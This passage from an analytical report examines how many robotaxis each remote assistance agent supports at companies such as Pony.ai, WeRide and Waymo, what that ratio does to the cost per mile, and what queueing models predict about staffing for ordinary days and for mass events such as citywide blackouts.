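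Lou and Peng also described the job differently. Peng used the word "monitor", but someone who continuously monitored 20 moving cars could give each one only three seconds of attention a minute. Lou said that assistance was "request-based" and consisted of suggestions, which makes 20 cars per person much more plausible. Peng was probably using "monitor" loosely, as Zoox's general counsel did in his letter to Senator Markey.

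Lou attributed the improvement partly to work that assistants no longer do. The cars can interpret a traffic officer's gestures without human support, and nobody has to confirm a passenger's status or inspect the cabin at pick-up and drop-off. If each of 20 cars made 20 trips a day, with two 15-second checks per trip, the checks would take an assistant more than three hours a day. Removing them lets each assistant support more cars, but doesn't shorten the difficult requests. Some Waymo agents still do such checks, so the two companies' ratios cover different tasks.

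Three months later Peng said he was confident of reaching 1:30 by the end of 2025. Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) again expresses this as a capacity: one assistant "will be capable of monitoring 30 vehicles". In May 2026, when Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis, its executives gave investors no ratio. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said only that assistants provide high-level guidance and that the car's software is responsible for avoiding collisions. The last ratio the company has claimed to have reached is 1:20. It may have since met its 1:30 target and chosen to discuss newer achievements instead, or it may have missed the target.

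Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to its Hong Kong filing of third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At 20 vehicles per assistant, the company would need 138 assistants on duty, and at 30 it would need 92. On a normal day the extra 46 people might only add cost, but if the whole fleet stopped, they would be a third of the 138 available to help.

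The number of vehicles per assistant will soon become harder to interpret. Peng told investors in May that a new driverless light truck would share the robotaxis' remote assistance and ground support, and would operate at scale from early 2027. A company could report an assistant who covers 30 robotaxis and ten trucks as either 1:30 or 1:40.

### The Chinese limit of three cars per officer

Pony.ai's starting point of three vehicles per assistant matches a legal limit. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to a passage from the newsletter AV Market Strategist reprinted by Human Progress (2026). The newsletter attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers.

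The limit most likely comes from trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023. They allowed fully automated taxis to operate in designated areas with a remote safety officer instead of one on board, if the city government agreed and there was at least one remote officer for every three cars. A rule like this fixes a minimum number of staff however rarely the cars need help, so an officer with three reliable cars might have almost nothing to do.

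If the rule had held Pony.ai at three vehicles per assistant, its assistants may already have been able to support many more. In that case, part of the increase to 20 a year later came from regulators, and the cars did not become nearly seven times less demanding. The rule matters less for interpreting WeRide's 10 in 2024, which was already above the limit.

It is unclear how WeRide could have exceeded the required ratio. AV Market Strategist says that the requirement has since loosened, but names neither a date nor an authority. Perhaps some cities allowed higher ratios before 2025, or WeRide may have been quoting how many vehicles each agent could handle while employing more agents to satisfy the rule. The company's statements do not make clear whether its published ratios are the average number of vehicles per agent or the most an agent can handle.

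Regulators can also affect the ratio by controlling fleet size. In May 2026 Han said the authorities had halted approvals for additional driverless vehicles after an accident involving Baidu in Wuhan, though existing cars could keep operating. During such a halt, a company can raise the number of vehicles per agent only by putting fewer agents on duty. Baidu runs Apollo Go, one of the largest Chinese robotaxi services, but the table below gives no ratio for it because no figure was traceable to the company.

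### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's remote operators work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California. Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy and business development, wrote to Markey that the operators may take direct control of a car only after every other action has failed. She said this lets Tesla promptly move a car out of a "compromising position". Futurism reported that the operators can take control only at speeds of up to 10 miles per hour.

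Direct control would affect how many cars each operator can support. Driving a stuck car 200 metres to a side street at 10 miles per hour takes 45 seconds, during which the operator can't help any other car. The attempts that have to come first also take time. But a successful move could avoid a visit by field staff, who might need half an hour to reach the car. Tesla could therefore have fewer vehicles per remote operator than a rival and still clear blocked roads faster.

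Markey called Tesla's refusal to say how often its cars need help "especially concerning" because its remote staff can drive them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued that companies hide such numbers because the data would reveal how limited their systems are. She may be right, but a company with excellent numbers might also want to keep them from competitors, so we can infer little from Tesla's refusal alone.

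A ratio for Tesla's remote centres would have left out some of the people supervising its cars. When the Austin service opened in the summer of 2025, employees rode in the cars as safety monitors. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that the robotaxis were driving without safety monitors. Electrek, a news site, reported at the time that Tesla appeared to have moved the supervision into cars that followed the robotaxis for the whole trip. If so, each of those robotaxis had at least one person assigned to it, not counting remote staff in Austin or Palo Alto. Someone in a following car has to watch continuously and can watch only one robotaxi, so the staffing would be close to that of an ordinary taxi.

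Zoox, which Amazon owns, has all of its remote agents in the United States and doesn't publish a ratio of vehicles to agents either. Its managers can adjust the ratio during the day by taking robotaxis out of service when agents are too busy, so a single figure would describe it poorly.

### How far to trust an earnings call

An executive who gives investors a false figure for current operations may face claims from shareholders, while American securities law protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings. WeRide's claim to have reached 40 vehicles per agent therefore deserves more weight than Pony.ai's prediction of 30. It is also reasonable to accept that both companies increased the number substantially, since each used the increase to explain costs that investors will eventually see in the accounts.

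The size of the increase is less certain. The ratio has no standard definition, and no analyst on WeRide's two calls in 2026 asked whether the 40 included parked cars, test vehicles or agents on a break. Companies also choose when to report it. Pony.ai gave the ratio on two consecutive calls while it was improving, but not on its May 2026 call.

Cutting the cost of remote assistance may also have shifted work to ground staff. At WeRide, however, both kinds of labour seem to have fallen, since Li mentioned similar gains for its "grid operator", apparently the ground staff who look after cars in a given area. Pony.ai advertises rescue teams that arrive within minutes but has not said how many people this takes.

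An approximate ratio may be enough for investors who want to know what remote assistance costs per car. It is much less useful to city officials, who would need to know after a blackout how many agents were logged in, how busy they already were, and how long the last car in the queue waited. WeRide's ratio implies about 25 agents for China, but the company has not indicated to investors how many more it could call in.

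| Operator | Date | Vehicles per agent | What is counted | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless vehicles per remote assistance agent | Cruise |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by agents on duty | Outside calculation from Waymo's two counts |
| Pony.ai | Early 2024 | 3 | Not stated; equal to the legal limit | Pony.ai |
| Pony.ai | Early 2025 | Up to 20 | Capacity of one assistant | Pony.ai |
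| Pony.ai | Target for end of 2025 | 30 | Capacity of one assistant | Pony.ai; not confirmed as reached |
| WeRide, China | 2024 | 10, or 10–20 | Not stated | WeRide, in two versions |
| WeRide, China | End of 2025 | 40 | Not stated | WeRide |
| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Medium-term target | 10 | Not stated | WeRide |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | Spring 2026 | 3 | Not stated; staff probably on board | Elektroniktidningen, from a newsletter |
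| Baidu Apollo Go | – | No traceable figure | – | – |
| Tesla | Early 2026 | Not published | – | – |
| Zoox | Early 2026 | Not published | – | – |

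## How the ratio enters the cost of a robotaxi mile

WeRide and Pony.ai offer investors their ratios as evidence that a ride is becoming cheaper to provide. The size of the saving also depends on what an agent costs per hour and how far the cars drive:

agent cost per mile = hourly cost of an agent ÷ (vehicles per agent × miles per vehicle-hour)

In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles drove about 4 million miles a week, or 7.94 miles per vehicle per hour, including hours when the car is parked. An agent who costs $30 an hour therefore adds $3.78 to the cost of each mile when supporting one car, and about 9 cents when supporting 43, the ratio outsiders calculate for Waymo.

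| Vehicles per agent | Agent time on duty per vehicle per day | Cost per mile at $30 an hour | Cost per mile at $10 an hour | Cost per vehicle per year at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | $3.78 | $1.26 | $262,800 |
| 3 | 8 hours | $1.26 | $0.42 | $87,600 |
| 10 | 2 hours 24 minutes | $0.38 | $0.13 | $26,280 |
| 20 | 1 hour 12 minutes | $0.19 | $0.06 | $13,140 |
| 43 | 33 minutes | $0.09 | $0.03 | $6,110 |
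| 100 | 14 minutes | $0.04 | $0.01 | $2,630 |

The ratio and the mileage have to describe the same cars. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent includes parked cars, so it should be paired with 7.94 miles an hour, while the estimate of 23 moving cars per agent should be paired with 15 miles an hour. Both pairs give 9 cents a mile. Combining 23 cars with 7.94 miles an hour would nearly double the apparent cost.

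The agent cost per mile depends as much on mileage as on the ratio. At 15 five-kilometre trips a day, each of WeRide's cars in China covers just under 2 passenger miles per calendar hour. At $30 an hour, an agent supporting 40 of them would cost 39 cents per passenger mile, about the same as an agent supporting ten of Waymo's cars. WeRide's actual cost is probably much lower because wages are lower in China. Still, a company with 40 vehicles per agent may spend more on agents per mile than one with 20.

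### What an hour of an agent's time costs

The $30 cost of a seat-hour is an assumption, and it covers more than wages. With five employees per seat, each paid for 2,080 hours a year, a company pays for 10,400 hours to staff a seat for the 8,760 hours in a year. At $30 per seat-hour, that comes to about $25 per paid hour. If payroll taxes and benefits add 30% to wages, the agent earns a little over $19 an hour.

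DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a cost model that French transport officials built with the industry, provides a check on this figure. It assumes that a driver costs an employer €40,000 a year and a remote operator 1.25 times as much, because the operator needs a driving licence for the type of vehicle plus extra training. Over a French working year of about 1,600 hours, the operator's €50,000 comes to €31 an hour. The workstation and premises add €15,000 a year per post. On these figures, $30 is a little low for a European service.

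It may be low for some American companies too. Interiano told Markey that Aurora's agents, some of them former commercial drivers, are eligible for annual bonuses and company shares.

McNamara gave Markey no pay figures for Waymo, but about half of its agents work in the Philippines, where vendors handle oversight under Waymo's direct supervision. A vendor's rate would have to cover supervisors, offices and profit as well as wages. If that rate were $10 per seat-hour, an illustrative figure, Waymo's average would be $20 and agents would cost 5.9 cents a mile instead of 8.8, saving about $6 million a year on 70 seats. To save as much with only US agents, Waymo would have to go from 43 vehicles per agent to about 64.

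So a company can cut the cost of assistance by a third without changing its ratio or improving its software, though it has to spend some of the saving on making the arrangement work. Waymo requires its Philippine agents to speak English at an upper-intermediate level and retrains all agents every six months. It also keeps its Event Response Team in the United States, which limits how much of the work it can move abroad.

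Cheaper agents also reduce the savings from assigning more vehicles to each one. Going from 43 vehicles per agent to 100 saves 5 cents a mile at $30 an hour, but less than 2 cents at $10. On the assumptions above, a law that kept the work in the United States would raise Waymo's spending on agents by half and give the company more to gain from a higher ratio.

### What the published models assumed

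Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at MIT, gave an early warning about the cost of supervising robotaxis. They used data from San Francisco's taxi business to estimate the cost per mile if robotaxis replaced the drivers. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* reported their estimate as $1.58 to $6.01, compared with 72 cents for a car that its owner drives. They put remote oversight at $211,662 a year, 22 times their figure for insurance. That works out to $24 an hour for one operator position staffed around the clock. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), they concluded that robotaxis could compete with older private cars only if remote operators earned well below the minimum wage.

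Several of the model's assumptions are out of date. Its economies of scale ran out at about ten taxis. At Waymo's current mileage, $211,662 adds 30 cents to the cost of a mile when spread over ten cars, but only 7 cents when spread over 43. The model also included $250,000 for a taxi medallion, which Waymo's cars do not need because California licenses them separately from taxis. Both assumptions overstate the cost of a mile, but the $15,000 price for the autonomous vehicle, which the paper describes as unrealistically low, understates it.

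Nunes and Hernandez's argument about empty time has held up better. The journal version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), lists low utilisation and impractical profit expectations among the obstacles. A robotaxi that did not pool riders could match the cost of a private car only if utilisation rose from 52% to 100% and profit fell from 27 cents a mile to 17. No taxi can reach 100%, because it has to drive to its next passenger. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) still describes future competitiveness with private cars as uncertain. The agency also found that robotaxis cost riders more than ride-hailing in the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed.

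DGITM's model takes the ratio as an input, so it shows directly how the ratio affects cost. The model compares a service of ten automated passenger cars with the same service using drivers. Each car's automation costs €50,000, spread over ten years, plus €12,000 a year for software. Launching the service costs €300,000. Remote operators advise the cars, and field operators travel to the ones that remote help can't move.

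With one car per remote operator and one per field operator, an automated service costs 172% more than a service with drivers. With four cars per operator of each type it costs 2% less, and with ten it costs 37% less. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the ratio. If each field operator covers ten cars, going from one car per remote operator to two cuts the total by an amount equal to 55% of the cost of the service with drivers, while going from nine to ten cuts it by 1% of that cost.

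The number of cars per field operator affects cost at least as much as the number per remote operator. With only two cars per field operator, the automated service costs 12% more than one with drivers, even when each remote operator covers ten cars. The tables stop at ten vehicles per operator, a ratio WeRide and Pony.ai say they have exceeded, and a ten-car fleet is more like a rural shuttle service than a robotaxi service in San Francisco. But the cost of field staff should still worry any company whose cars often need someone to come and move them.

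*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) covers the whole workforce, with bottom-up cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service. The researchers observed commercial robotaxis, interviewed 27 specialists in operations and regulation, and studied company and government documents. Nurullaeva also collected data from existing taxi companies, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

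They found that labour remains a significant cost for robotaxis, but the total is still lower than for taxis. Costs were very sensitive to the ratio when each worker supported few vehicles, though companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. This agrees with the formula, in which each doubling of the ratio saves half as much as the one before. Utilisation and annual mileage had the greatest influence on whether robotaxis could compete.

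They estimated that frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76% if robotaxis replaced taxis, and that the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. That leaves 24 to 43 jobs for every 100 today. If the 100 were all drivers, with one on duty per car, remote agents would hold about five of the remaining jobs at 20 vehicles per agent and about two at 43. Most of the other remaining jobs would have to be on the ground. The rise in published ratios since 2024 therefore changes the estimate by only a few percentage points, and any further large cut in jobs would have to come from depots and field crews.

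### Agents compared with other costs

The IEA reports that the driver accounts for more than half of the total cost of an ordinary taxi service. A robotaxi company instead pays for sensors, computers, extra maintenance and control centres. The IEA gives prices for the vehicles but not for the control centres, so the following table compares the cost of both per mile. It uses Waymo's February mileage, which is equivalent to about 69,500 miles per car per year. It also assumes that a driver costs $24 an hour and an agent costs $30, based on DGITM's figure of 1.25 times the cost of a driver.

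| Cost | Assumption | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $70,000 (IEA's figure for Waymo), used for five years | 20 cents |
| Insurance | $9,600 a year (Nunes and Hernandez) | 14 cents |
| Cleaning and checks at the depot | One hour per car per day at a driver's pay (DGITM) | 13 cents |
| Field staff | One per 43 cars, at 1.5 times a driver's pay (DGITM) | 11 cents |
| Remote agents | One per 43 cars at $30 an hour | 9 cents |
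| Electricity | 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at 20 cents | 8 cents |

These estimates are rough, and several could be wrong by half. They leave out finance, repairs, software development and depots. The last line also understates the cost of charging, because it omits charger installation, which Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* (2022) includes. Even so, remote assistance is one of the smaller costs at 43 vehicles per agent, though at 20 it would cost about as much as the car.

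The price of the car has been falling too. Waymo's older robotaxis, converted Jaguars with 40 sensors, cost more than $100,000 each, or 29 cents a mile on the same basis. Baidu says it builds its latest model for under $30,000, which would be less than 9 cents a mile. At that price, agents paid American rates would cost as much as the vehicles even if each agent supported 43 cars.

Empty miles raise every cost in the table, because only miles with a passenger bring in money. If 40% of miles are empty, 9 cents per mile driven becomes 15 cents per passenger mile. McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car* forecasts a total cost of about $1.30 a mile by 2035 for large-scale operations. At that cost, reducing empty miles from 40% to 30% would save 31 cents per passenger mile, while raising the ratio from 43 vehicles per agent to 100 would save about 8 cents. Better dispatch may therefore be worth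 more than a much smaller remote centre, which fits Kaplan and her co-authors' emphasis on utilisation.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* argues that high fixed costs will lead robotaxis to complement human ride-hailing drivers rather than fully replace them. A robotaxi company pays for its cars even during quiet hours, whereas a ride-hailing company pays drivers only for trips. If robotaxis handled the steady demand and human drivers handled the peaks, each robotaxi would drive more miles, so its share of an agent's wage would add less to the cost of each mile.

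Field response is the cost most closely tied to remote assistance. In DGITM's model, a remote request takes 3 minutes and a field visit takes 30, including travel. At the pay rates in the table, the request costs $1.50 and the visit $18. The central assumption is that 5% of requests need a visit, so 100 requests cost $150 in agents' working time and $90 in field workers' time. If an agent can avoid a visit by spending three more minutes on a request, the company spends another $1.50 and saves $18. Field workers are also harder to share, since a crew in Phoenix can't move a car in Austin, while an agent in Michigan can help cars in both cities.

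### Where the driver's other tasks go

A taxi driver also cleans the car, refuels it, helps with luggage, notices an open door and talks to the police after a crash. Automating the driving leaves these tasks for someone else. An early study, *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), found that automation had transformed the operator's role without eliminating it.

*A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), by the same researchers, draws on government data on occupations, observations, interviews and documents. It found that companies regroup tasks across the whole organisation, including jobs unrelated to driving. Roles changed in three ways, which the paper calls distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. These terms seem to mean that a company distributes the driver's work when it assigns cleaning to a depot and crashes to a specialist team,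 and consolidates work when one agent does the same small task for many cars. Remote assistance itself looks like scaffolding, since it is new work that supports the automated driver.

Remote agents take over some of the driver's old tasks, which affects the ratio. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote assistant named Yu who spends much of her day reminding riders to fasten seat belts, close doors properly and leave safety equipment alone. One angry caller was a first-time rider frightened by a normal U-turn, a call that better driving software would not have prevented. This kind of work grows with the number of passengers, so it could limit the ratio even if the cars stopped needing help on the road. Some companies give it to separate customer-service staff, but that would raise the ratio without changing total labour.

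### How much the business needs a higher ratio

At one person per car, the case for automation largely disappears. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) made this point about Aurora, which had to put an observer back in its trucks. Passengers may prefer an attendant, though. Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, reports an October 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., who on average would pay extra for an autonomous ride only if it came with an attendant. Most people had not yet seen a robotaxi at that time. An attendant paid $30 an hour would add $3.78 to the cost of each mile.

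Three cars per agent, the old Chinese limit, is still too few, because the agents alone would cost $1.26 a mile at American rates, almost as much as McKinsey forecasts for the entire service in 2035. Going from 3 to 20 cars per agent saves $1.07 a mile. Going from 20 to 43 saves another 10 cents, and eliminating agents altogether would then save only 9 more. The claim that robotaxi economics depend on a higher ratio therefore holds up to about 20 cars per agent, but is much weaker after that.

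Going from 10 cars per agent to 40 in a fleet of 1,000 would remove 75 agent positions and save less than $20 million a year, even if each agent cost $30 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the $231 million WeRide lost in 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen, which added that no robotaxi business is yet profitable.

Vogt argued in 2023 that cutting remote assistance further would save Cruise little. He had also opposed removing remote staff altogether, saying "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that," because they gave passengers peace of mind (Carrier Management, 2022). If Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20 cars per agent counted only moving cars, and those cars averaged 10 to 15 miles per hour, its agents cost 10 to 20 cents a mile. McKinsey estimates that a fleet of 1,000 cars in a typical American city cost $8.20 a mile in 2024. Agents would be about 1% to 2% of that, which supports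 Vogt's argument about savings. If the total falls to $1.30, the same 10 to 20 cents would be 8% to 15% of it.

Small savings per mile also matter more when compared with profit. Nunes and Hernandez worked with profits of 17 to 27 cents a mile, so the 5 cents that a company saves by going from 43 vehicles per agent to 100 would equal between a fifth and a third of its profit. The business could survive without this saving, but most executives would want it.

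The annual cost of remote assistance grows with the fleet. At 43 vehicles per agent and $30 an hour, 100,000 robotaxis would need about 2,330 agents on duty at any moment, at a cost of about $610 million a year. At 100 vehicles per agent, the same fleet would need about 1,330 fewer agents, and the cost would fall by nearly $350 million, to $263 million. A company can change its staffing within weeks, while a cheaper car takes years to design. Forecasts collected by the IEA put the world's robotaxi fleet at between 700,000 and 3 million in 2035, so the industry could spend billions of dollars a year on remote assistance even at lower wages.

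## What staffing models predict for ordinary days and for mass events

A robotaxi company can support more vehicles per agent as its fleet grows, even if each car requests help as often as before. Random bursts of requests are smaller relative to the total in a large fleet, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare agents. This advantage depends on cars requesting help independently. When a blackout turns off a city's traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, and a company that had plenty of free agents that morning may have far too few.

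### Ordinary days

Offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the agent time per request, in hours. If each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds (both illustrative figures), a fleet of 3,000 vehicles has an offered load of 3,000 × 1/120 = 25. An average of 25 agents would then be busy if no car ever had to wait.

A company with exactly 25 agents would fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and agents can't save up quiet minutes for busy ones. If requests are independent, the number of cars needing help at a given moment follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here that is 5, so the number will often be as low as 20 or as high as 30. The square-root staffing rule adds a reserve equal to some multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of two, the rule is:

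agents = load + 2 × √load

| Vehicles | Offered load | Agents | Vehicles per agent | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 6 | 50 | 42% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 25 | 35 | 86 | 71% | 4% |
| 30,000 | 250 | 282 | 106 | 89% | 3% |

The last column comes from the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, and assumes the length of requests varies randomly around 30 seconds. Cars that have to wait would wait about 9 seconds on average in the smallest fleet and 1 second in the largest.

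When the fleet grows tenfold, the load grows tenfold, but the reserve grows only about threefold. Vehicles per agent therefore rise from 50 to 86 to 106 over two tenfold increases, with no improvement in the driving software. Some of the increase that WeRide and Pony.ai reported may have come from fleet growth. The gain shrinks as the ratio approaches 120 vehicles per agent, the point at which these agents would be busy all the time. It also depends on sharing agents across the whole fleet. Ten separate centres, each covering 3,000 vehicles, would need 350 agents in total instead of 282.

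A larger pool of agents has proportionally less spare capacity to cover a wrong forecast. If requests rose by 13% on a rainy evening, the 30,000-vehicle fleet's 282 agents would be fully occupied and the queue would keep growing. The 3,000-vehicle fleet could handle an increase of nearly 40%, and the smallest fleet could handle more than double its usual load.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, modeled this problem with an average arrival rate that is itself random, typically because of forecasting errors. They found that square-root staffing is no longer valid when this uncertainty outweighs the ordinary randomness of arrivals. For 300 vehicles, a 10% forecast error changes the load by 0.25, which is small beside a standard deviation of 1.6. For 30,000 vehicles, the same percentage error changes the load by 25, which is more than the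 standard deviation of 16. In such cases, Bassamboo and colleagues got accurate answers from a "newsvendor" calculation, which weighs the cost of an idle agent against the cost of being one agent short.

### A queue of 800 vehicles

In a mass event, the requests share a cause, so fewer requests on one street no longer offset more on another. Enough cars are also waiting to reduce the number of new requests, since a car that is waiting for an agent doesn't send another. Queueing theorists call a model that includes this effect a closed queue, because a fixed number of customers circulates through it.

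In this example, 800 vehicles are in the affected area, each drives for an average of 5 minutes between requests, and each request takes 1 minute of an agent's time. Seventy agents are available, which is the number Waymo reported having on duty worldwide. All of these figures are assumptions, not measurements from a real event.

Each vehicle repeats a cycle of driving, waiting and receiving help. As long as there is a queue, no agent is idle, so 70 agents complete 70 requests a minute. With 800 vehicles sharing them, each vehicle receives help once every 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and 1 with an agent, so it must spend the other 5.4 waiting. It stands still for 6.4 minutes of every 11.4, or 56% of the time. In general:

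wait = (vehicles × agent time ÷ agents) − driving time − agent time

With 35 agents, the cycle lasts 22.9 minutes, the wait is 16.9 minutes and each vehicle stands still 78% of the time. The standing queue disappears when the cycle falls to 6 minutes, which takes 134 agents (800 ÷ 6 = 133.3, rounded up).

| Agents | Vehicles driving | Vehicles receiving help | Vehicles waiting | Wait per request |
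|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 175 | 35 | 590 | 16.9 minutes |
| 70 | 350 | 70 | 380 | 5.4 minutes |
| 134 | 667 | 133 | Close to none | Seconds |

A minute of help gives a vehicle five minutes of driving, so each busy agent keeps five vehicles driving while helping a sixth. This ratio does not improve with scale, so 8,000 vehicles in the same situation would need about 1,340 agents.

On an ordinary day, with each vehicle making one 30-second request an hour, the same 800 vehicles would have a load of 6.7 and need 12 agents. A pool of 70 would be nearly six times the size needed that day but still too small for the mass event. Each hour of driving creates 24 times as much work during the event, because requests come 12 times as often and take twice as long.

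The wait depends heavily on how long each request takes and how often vehicles need help. With 70 agents, handling each request in 30 seconds would cut the wait from 5.4 minutes to 13 seconds, while taking 2 minutes would raise it to nearly 16 minutes. A company that prepares a quick standard response to dark traffic lights could therefore gain as much as one that doubles its staff. If vehicles drove for 10 minutes between requests instead of 5, the wait with 70 agents would be about 26 seconds.

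### Requests that arrive in batches

The closed queue describes an event that has been going on for a while, and waits may be even longer at the start. If all 800 cars stopped at the same instant, 70 agents would take about 11 minutes to reach the last one, and 35 agents would take about 22.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) develops a way to staff a remote centre that receives large batches of simultaneous requests. Each batch comes from a single vehicle, under a method called look-ahead assistance. A car approaching an uncertain scene sends its current state to the centre, where software simulates many possible futures and gives each one to a different operator, who chooses or draws a path for the car. By the time the car reaches the difficult spot, it has a set of human answers. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover unlikely futures or let several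 people judge the same one. Waymo, in contrast, assigns each request to one agent.

In the model, batches of jobs arrive at random times, and the number of jobs in each batch is roughly proportional to a size n. The centre has c × n operators, so c is the number of operators per unit of batch size. For example, a centre with 150 operators and batches of about 100 jobs has a c of 1.5.

Daw and colleagues proved that as n becomes very large while the timing of the batches stays the same, the number of jobs in the centre, divided by n, jumps with each batch and falls between batches. If job lengths follow the exponential distribution common in queueing models, this ratio falls at a constant rate while it is above c, because every operator is busy. Below c, some operators are idle, and the ratio falls more and more slowly as the remaining jobs finish.

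In this limit, the differences between individual jobs average out, and only the timing and size of the batches remain random. The required value of c therefore doesn't depend on n, and doubling the batch size exactly doubles the number of operators needed. Doubling the number of batches per hour requires less than twice as many operators, because they can handle some of the extra work in time they would otherwise spend idle.

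The researchers applied this to a fleet of driverless taxis in a dense city. They used New York data for each taxi's mileage, 70,000 miles a year, and considered the evening shift, when New York taxis drive 63% of their miles. They used Cruise's 2018 figure of one disengagement every 5,205 miles. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automated system gives up control or its human driver takes over. They assumed that a job takes 1 minute and that batch sizes vary around 100, 250 or 500. They then looked for the staffing level at which the chance of all operators being busy was 1 in 1,000.

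For small fleets, this method could need more operators than taxis. With 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 needed at most 1,000 operators. Since staffing is proportional to batch size, batches of 250 would need at most 500 operators, and batches of 100 at most 200. If the evening shift lasts 12 hours, 1,000 taxis have about two disengagements an hour on these inputs. With batches of 100, just over three operators would be busy on average, so a staff of 200 would be idle more than 98% of the time. The offered load has almost no effect on staffing here, because the centre has to be large enough for the next batch.

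In larger fleets, batches overlap and operators are busier. For all peak-hour traffic in the Los Angeles area, the model gives 21.5 operators per unit of batch size, with each operator busy 84% of the time. Minneapolis has slightly less than half the mileage but needs 11.7, with operators busy 75% of the time. These figures require only that an arriving batch finds at least one free operator. If the whole batch must start at once, the operator counts rise to 22.9 for Los Angeles and 13.2 for Minneapolis.

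For frequent, moderate batches, the paper's formulas lead to a version of the square-root rule:

agents = load + 2 × √(load × (batch size + 1) ÷ 2)

A batch size of one gives the ordinary rule. Suppose the 3,000 vehicles in the first example send the same number of requests, but in groups of ten, perhaps because a fire engine closes a street. The load is still 25, but the company needs 49 agents instead of 35, and vehicles per agent fall from 86 to 61. A planner who knows only the hourly total of requests can't tell which number of agents is needed. Daw and colleagues concluded that treating batches as just an increase in the arrival rate always leaves a centre understaffed. They cautioned that this kind of approximation may fail when batches are rare, and citywide blackouts are very rare.

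Their main result applies to vehicles as well as simulated scenarios, since the mathematics doesn't depend on where a batch comes from. The journal version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025), presents it as a general result for services that receive many requests at or near the same time. In these examples, the pools with more vehicles per agent on an ordinary day take longer to clear the queue in a mass event. If 10% of a fleet stopped at once and each car needed a minute of help, the six agents from the first example would clear their 30 cars in 5 minutes, assuming they dropped everything else. On the same assumption, 35 agents would take almost 9 minutes to clear 300 cars, and 282 agents almost 11 minutes to clear 3,000.

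The limit assumes that the lengths of jobs in a batch are independent, which fits a blackout poorly because agents facing the same dark junction may all find it slow. When Daw and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 jobs in which some or all had related lengths, the queue followed a noticeably different course. They left the theory of such batches to future work.

### Every vehicle in the United States

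Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. The calculation uses the Erlang C formula and five main inputs:

- At the busiest hour on a Friday, 25.3 million vehicles are on the road during the day shift and 17.7 million during the night shift.
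- Each vehicle needs an operator once every 397 hours, based on Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California and an average speed of 45 kilometres (28 miles) per hour.
- The operator takes 5 minutes to deal with each request.
- The chance that a vehicle needs help and finds no operator free is no higher than the chance that a human driver becomes incapacitated. Goodall estimated this from medical events among airline pilots, at about one in 4 million hours.
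- Operators work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, so the total is twice the number needed for one day.

These inputs imply a daytime load of about 5,300. Roughly 5,600 operators would be on duty by day and 3,950 by night, and doubling their sum gives the published total. At the daytime peak there would be about 4,500 vehicles per operator.

The strict safety target has little effect on this result. Goodall tested target failure rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion and found that the strictest needed only 6.3% more operators. This follows from the square-root rule, because at such an enormous scale a reserve of a few hundred people is a small share of the total. Smaller fleets need a much larger reserve relative to their load for the same reliability. Under Goodall's inputs, a fleet driving Uber's worldwide mileage would have a load of about 28 but need 52 operators on duty.

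The request rate matters far more, and it is the weakest input in both Goodall's work and Daw's. Goodall used disengagements for lack of a better measure, acknowledging that they aren't the same as requests for help. The two rates can differ by more than a thousandfold. Cruise reported a disengagement every 5,205 miles in 2018, but in 2023 it said that a remote assistance session occurred every 4 to 5 miles.

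Goodall's results for other request rates are more useful for comparison with today's robotaxis. If each vehicle requested help once an hour and each request took one minute, the country would need 1.45 million operators, with each operator on duty at the peak supporting about 60 vehicles. Companies have published similar ratios. Goodall found that the 19,072 operator jobs could absorb less than 1% of the 4.4 million people employed as drivers, but at one request an hour, remote operation could absorb about a third.

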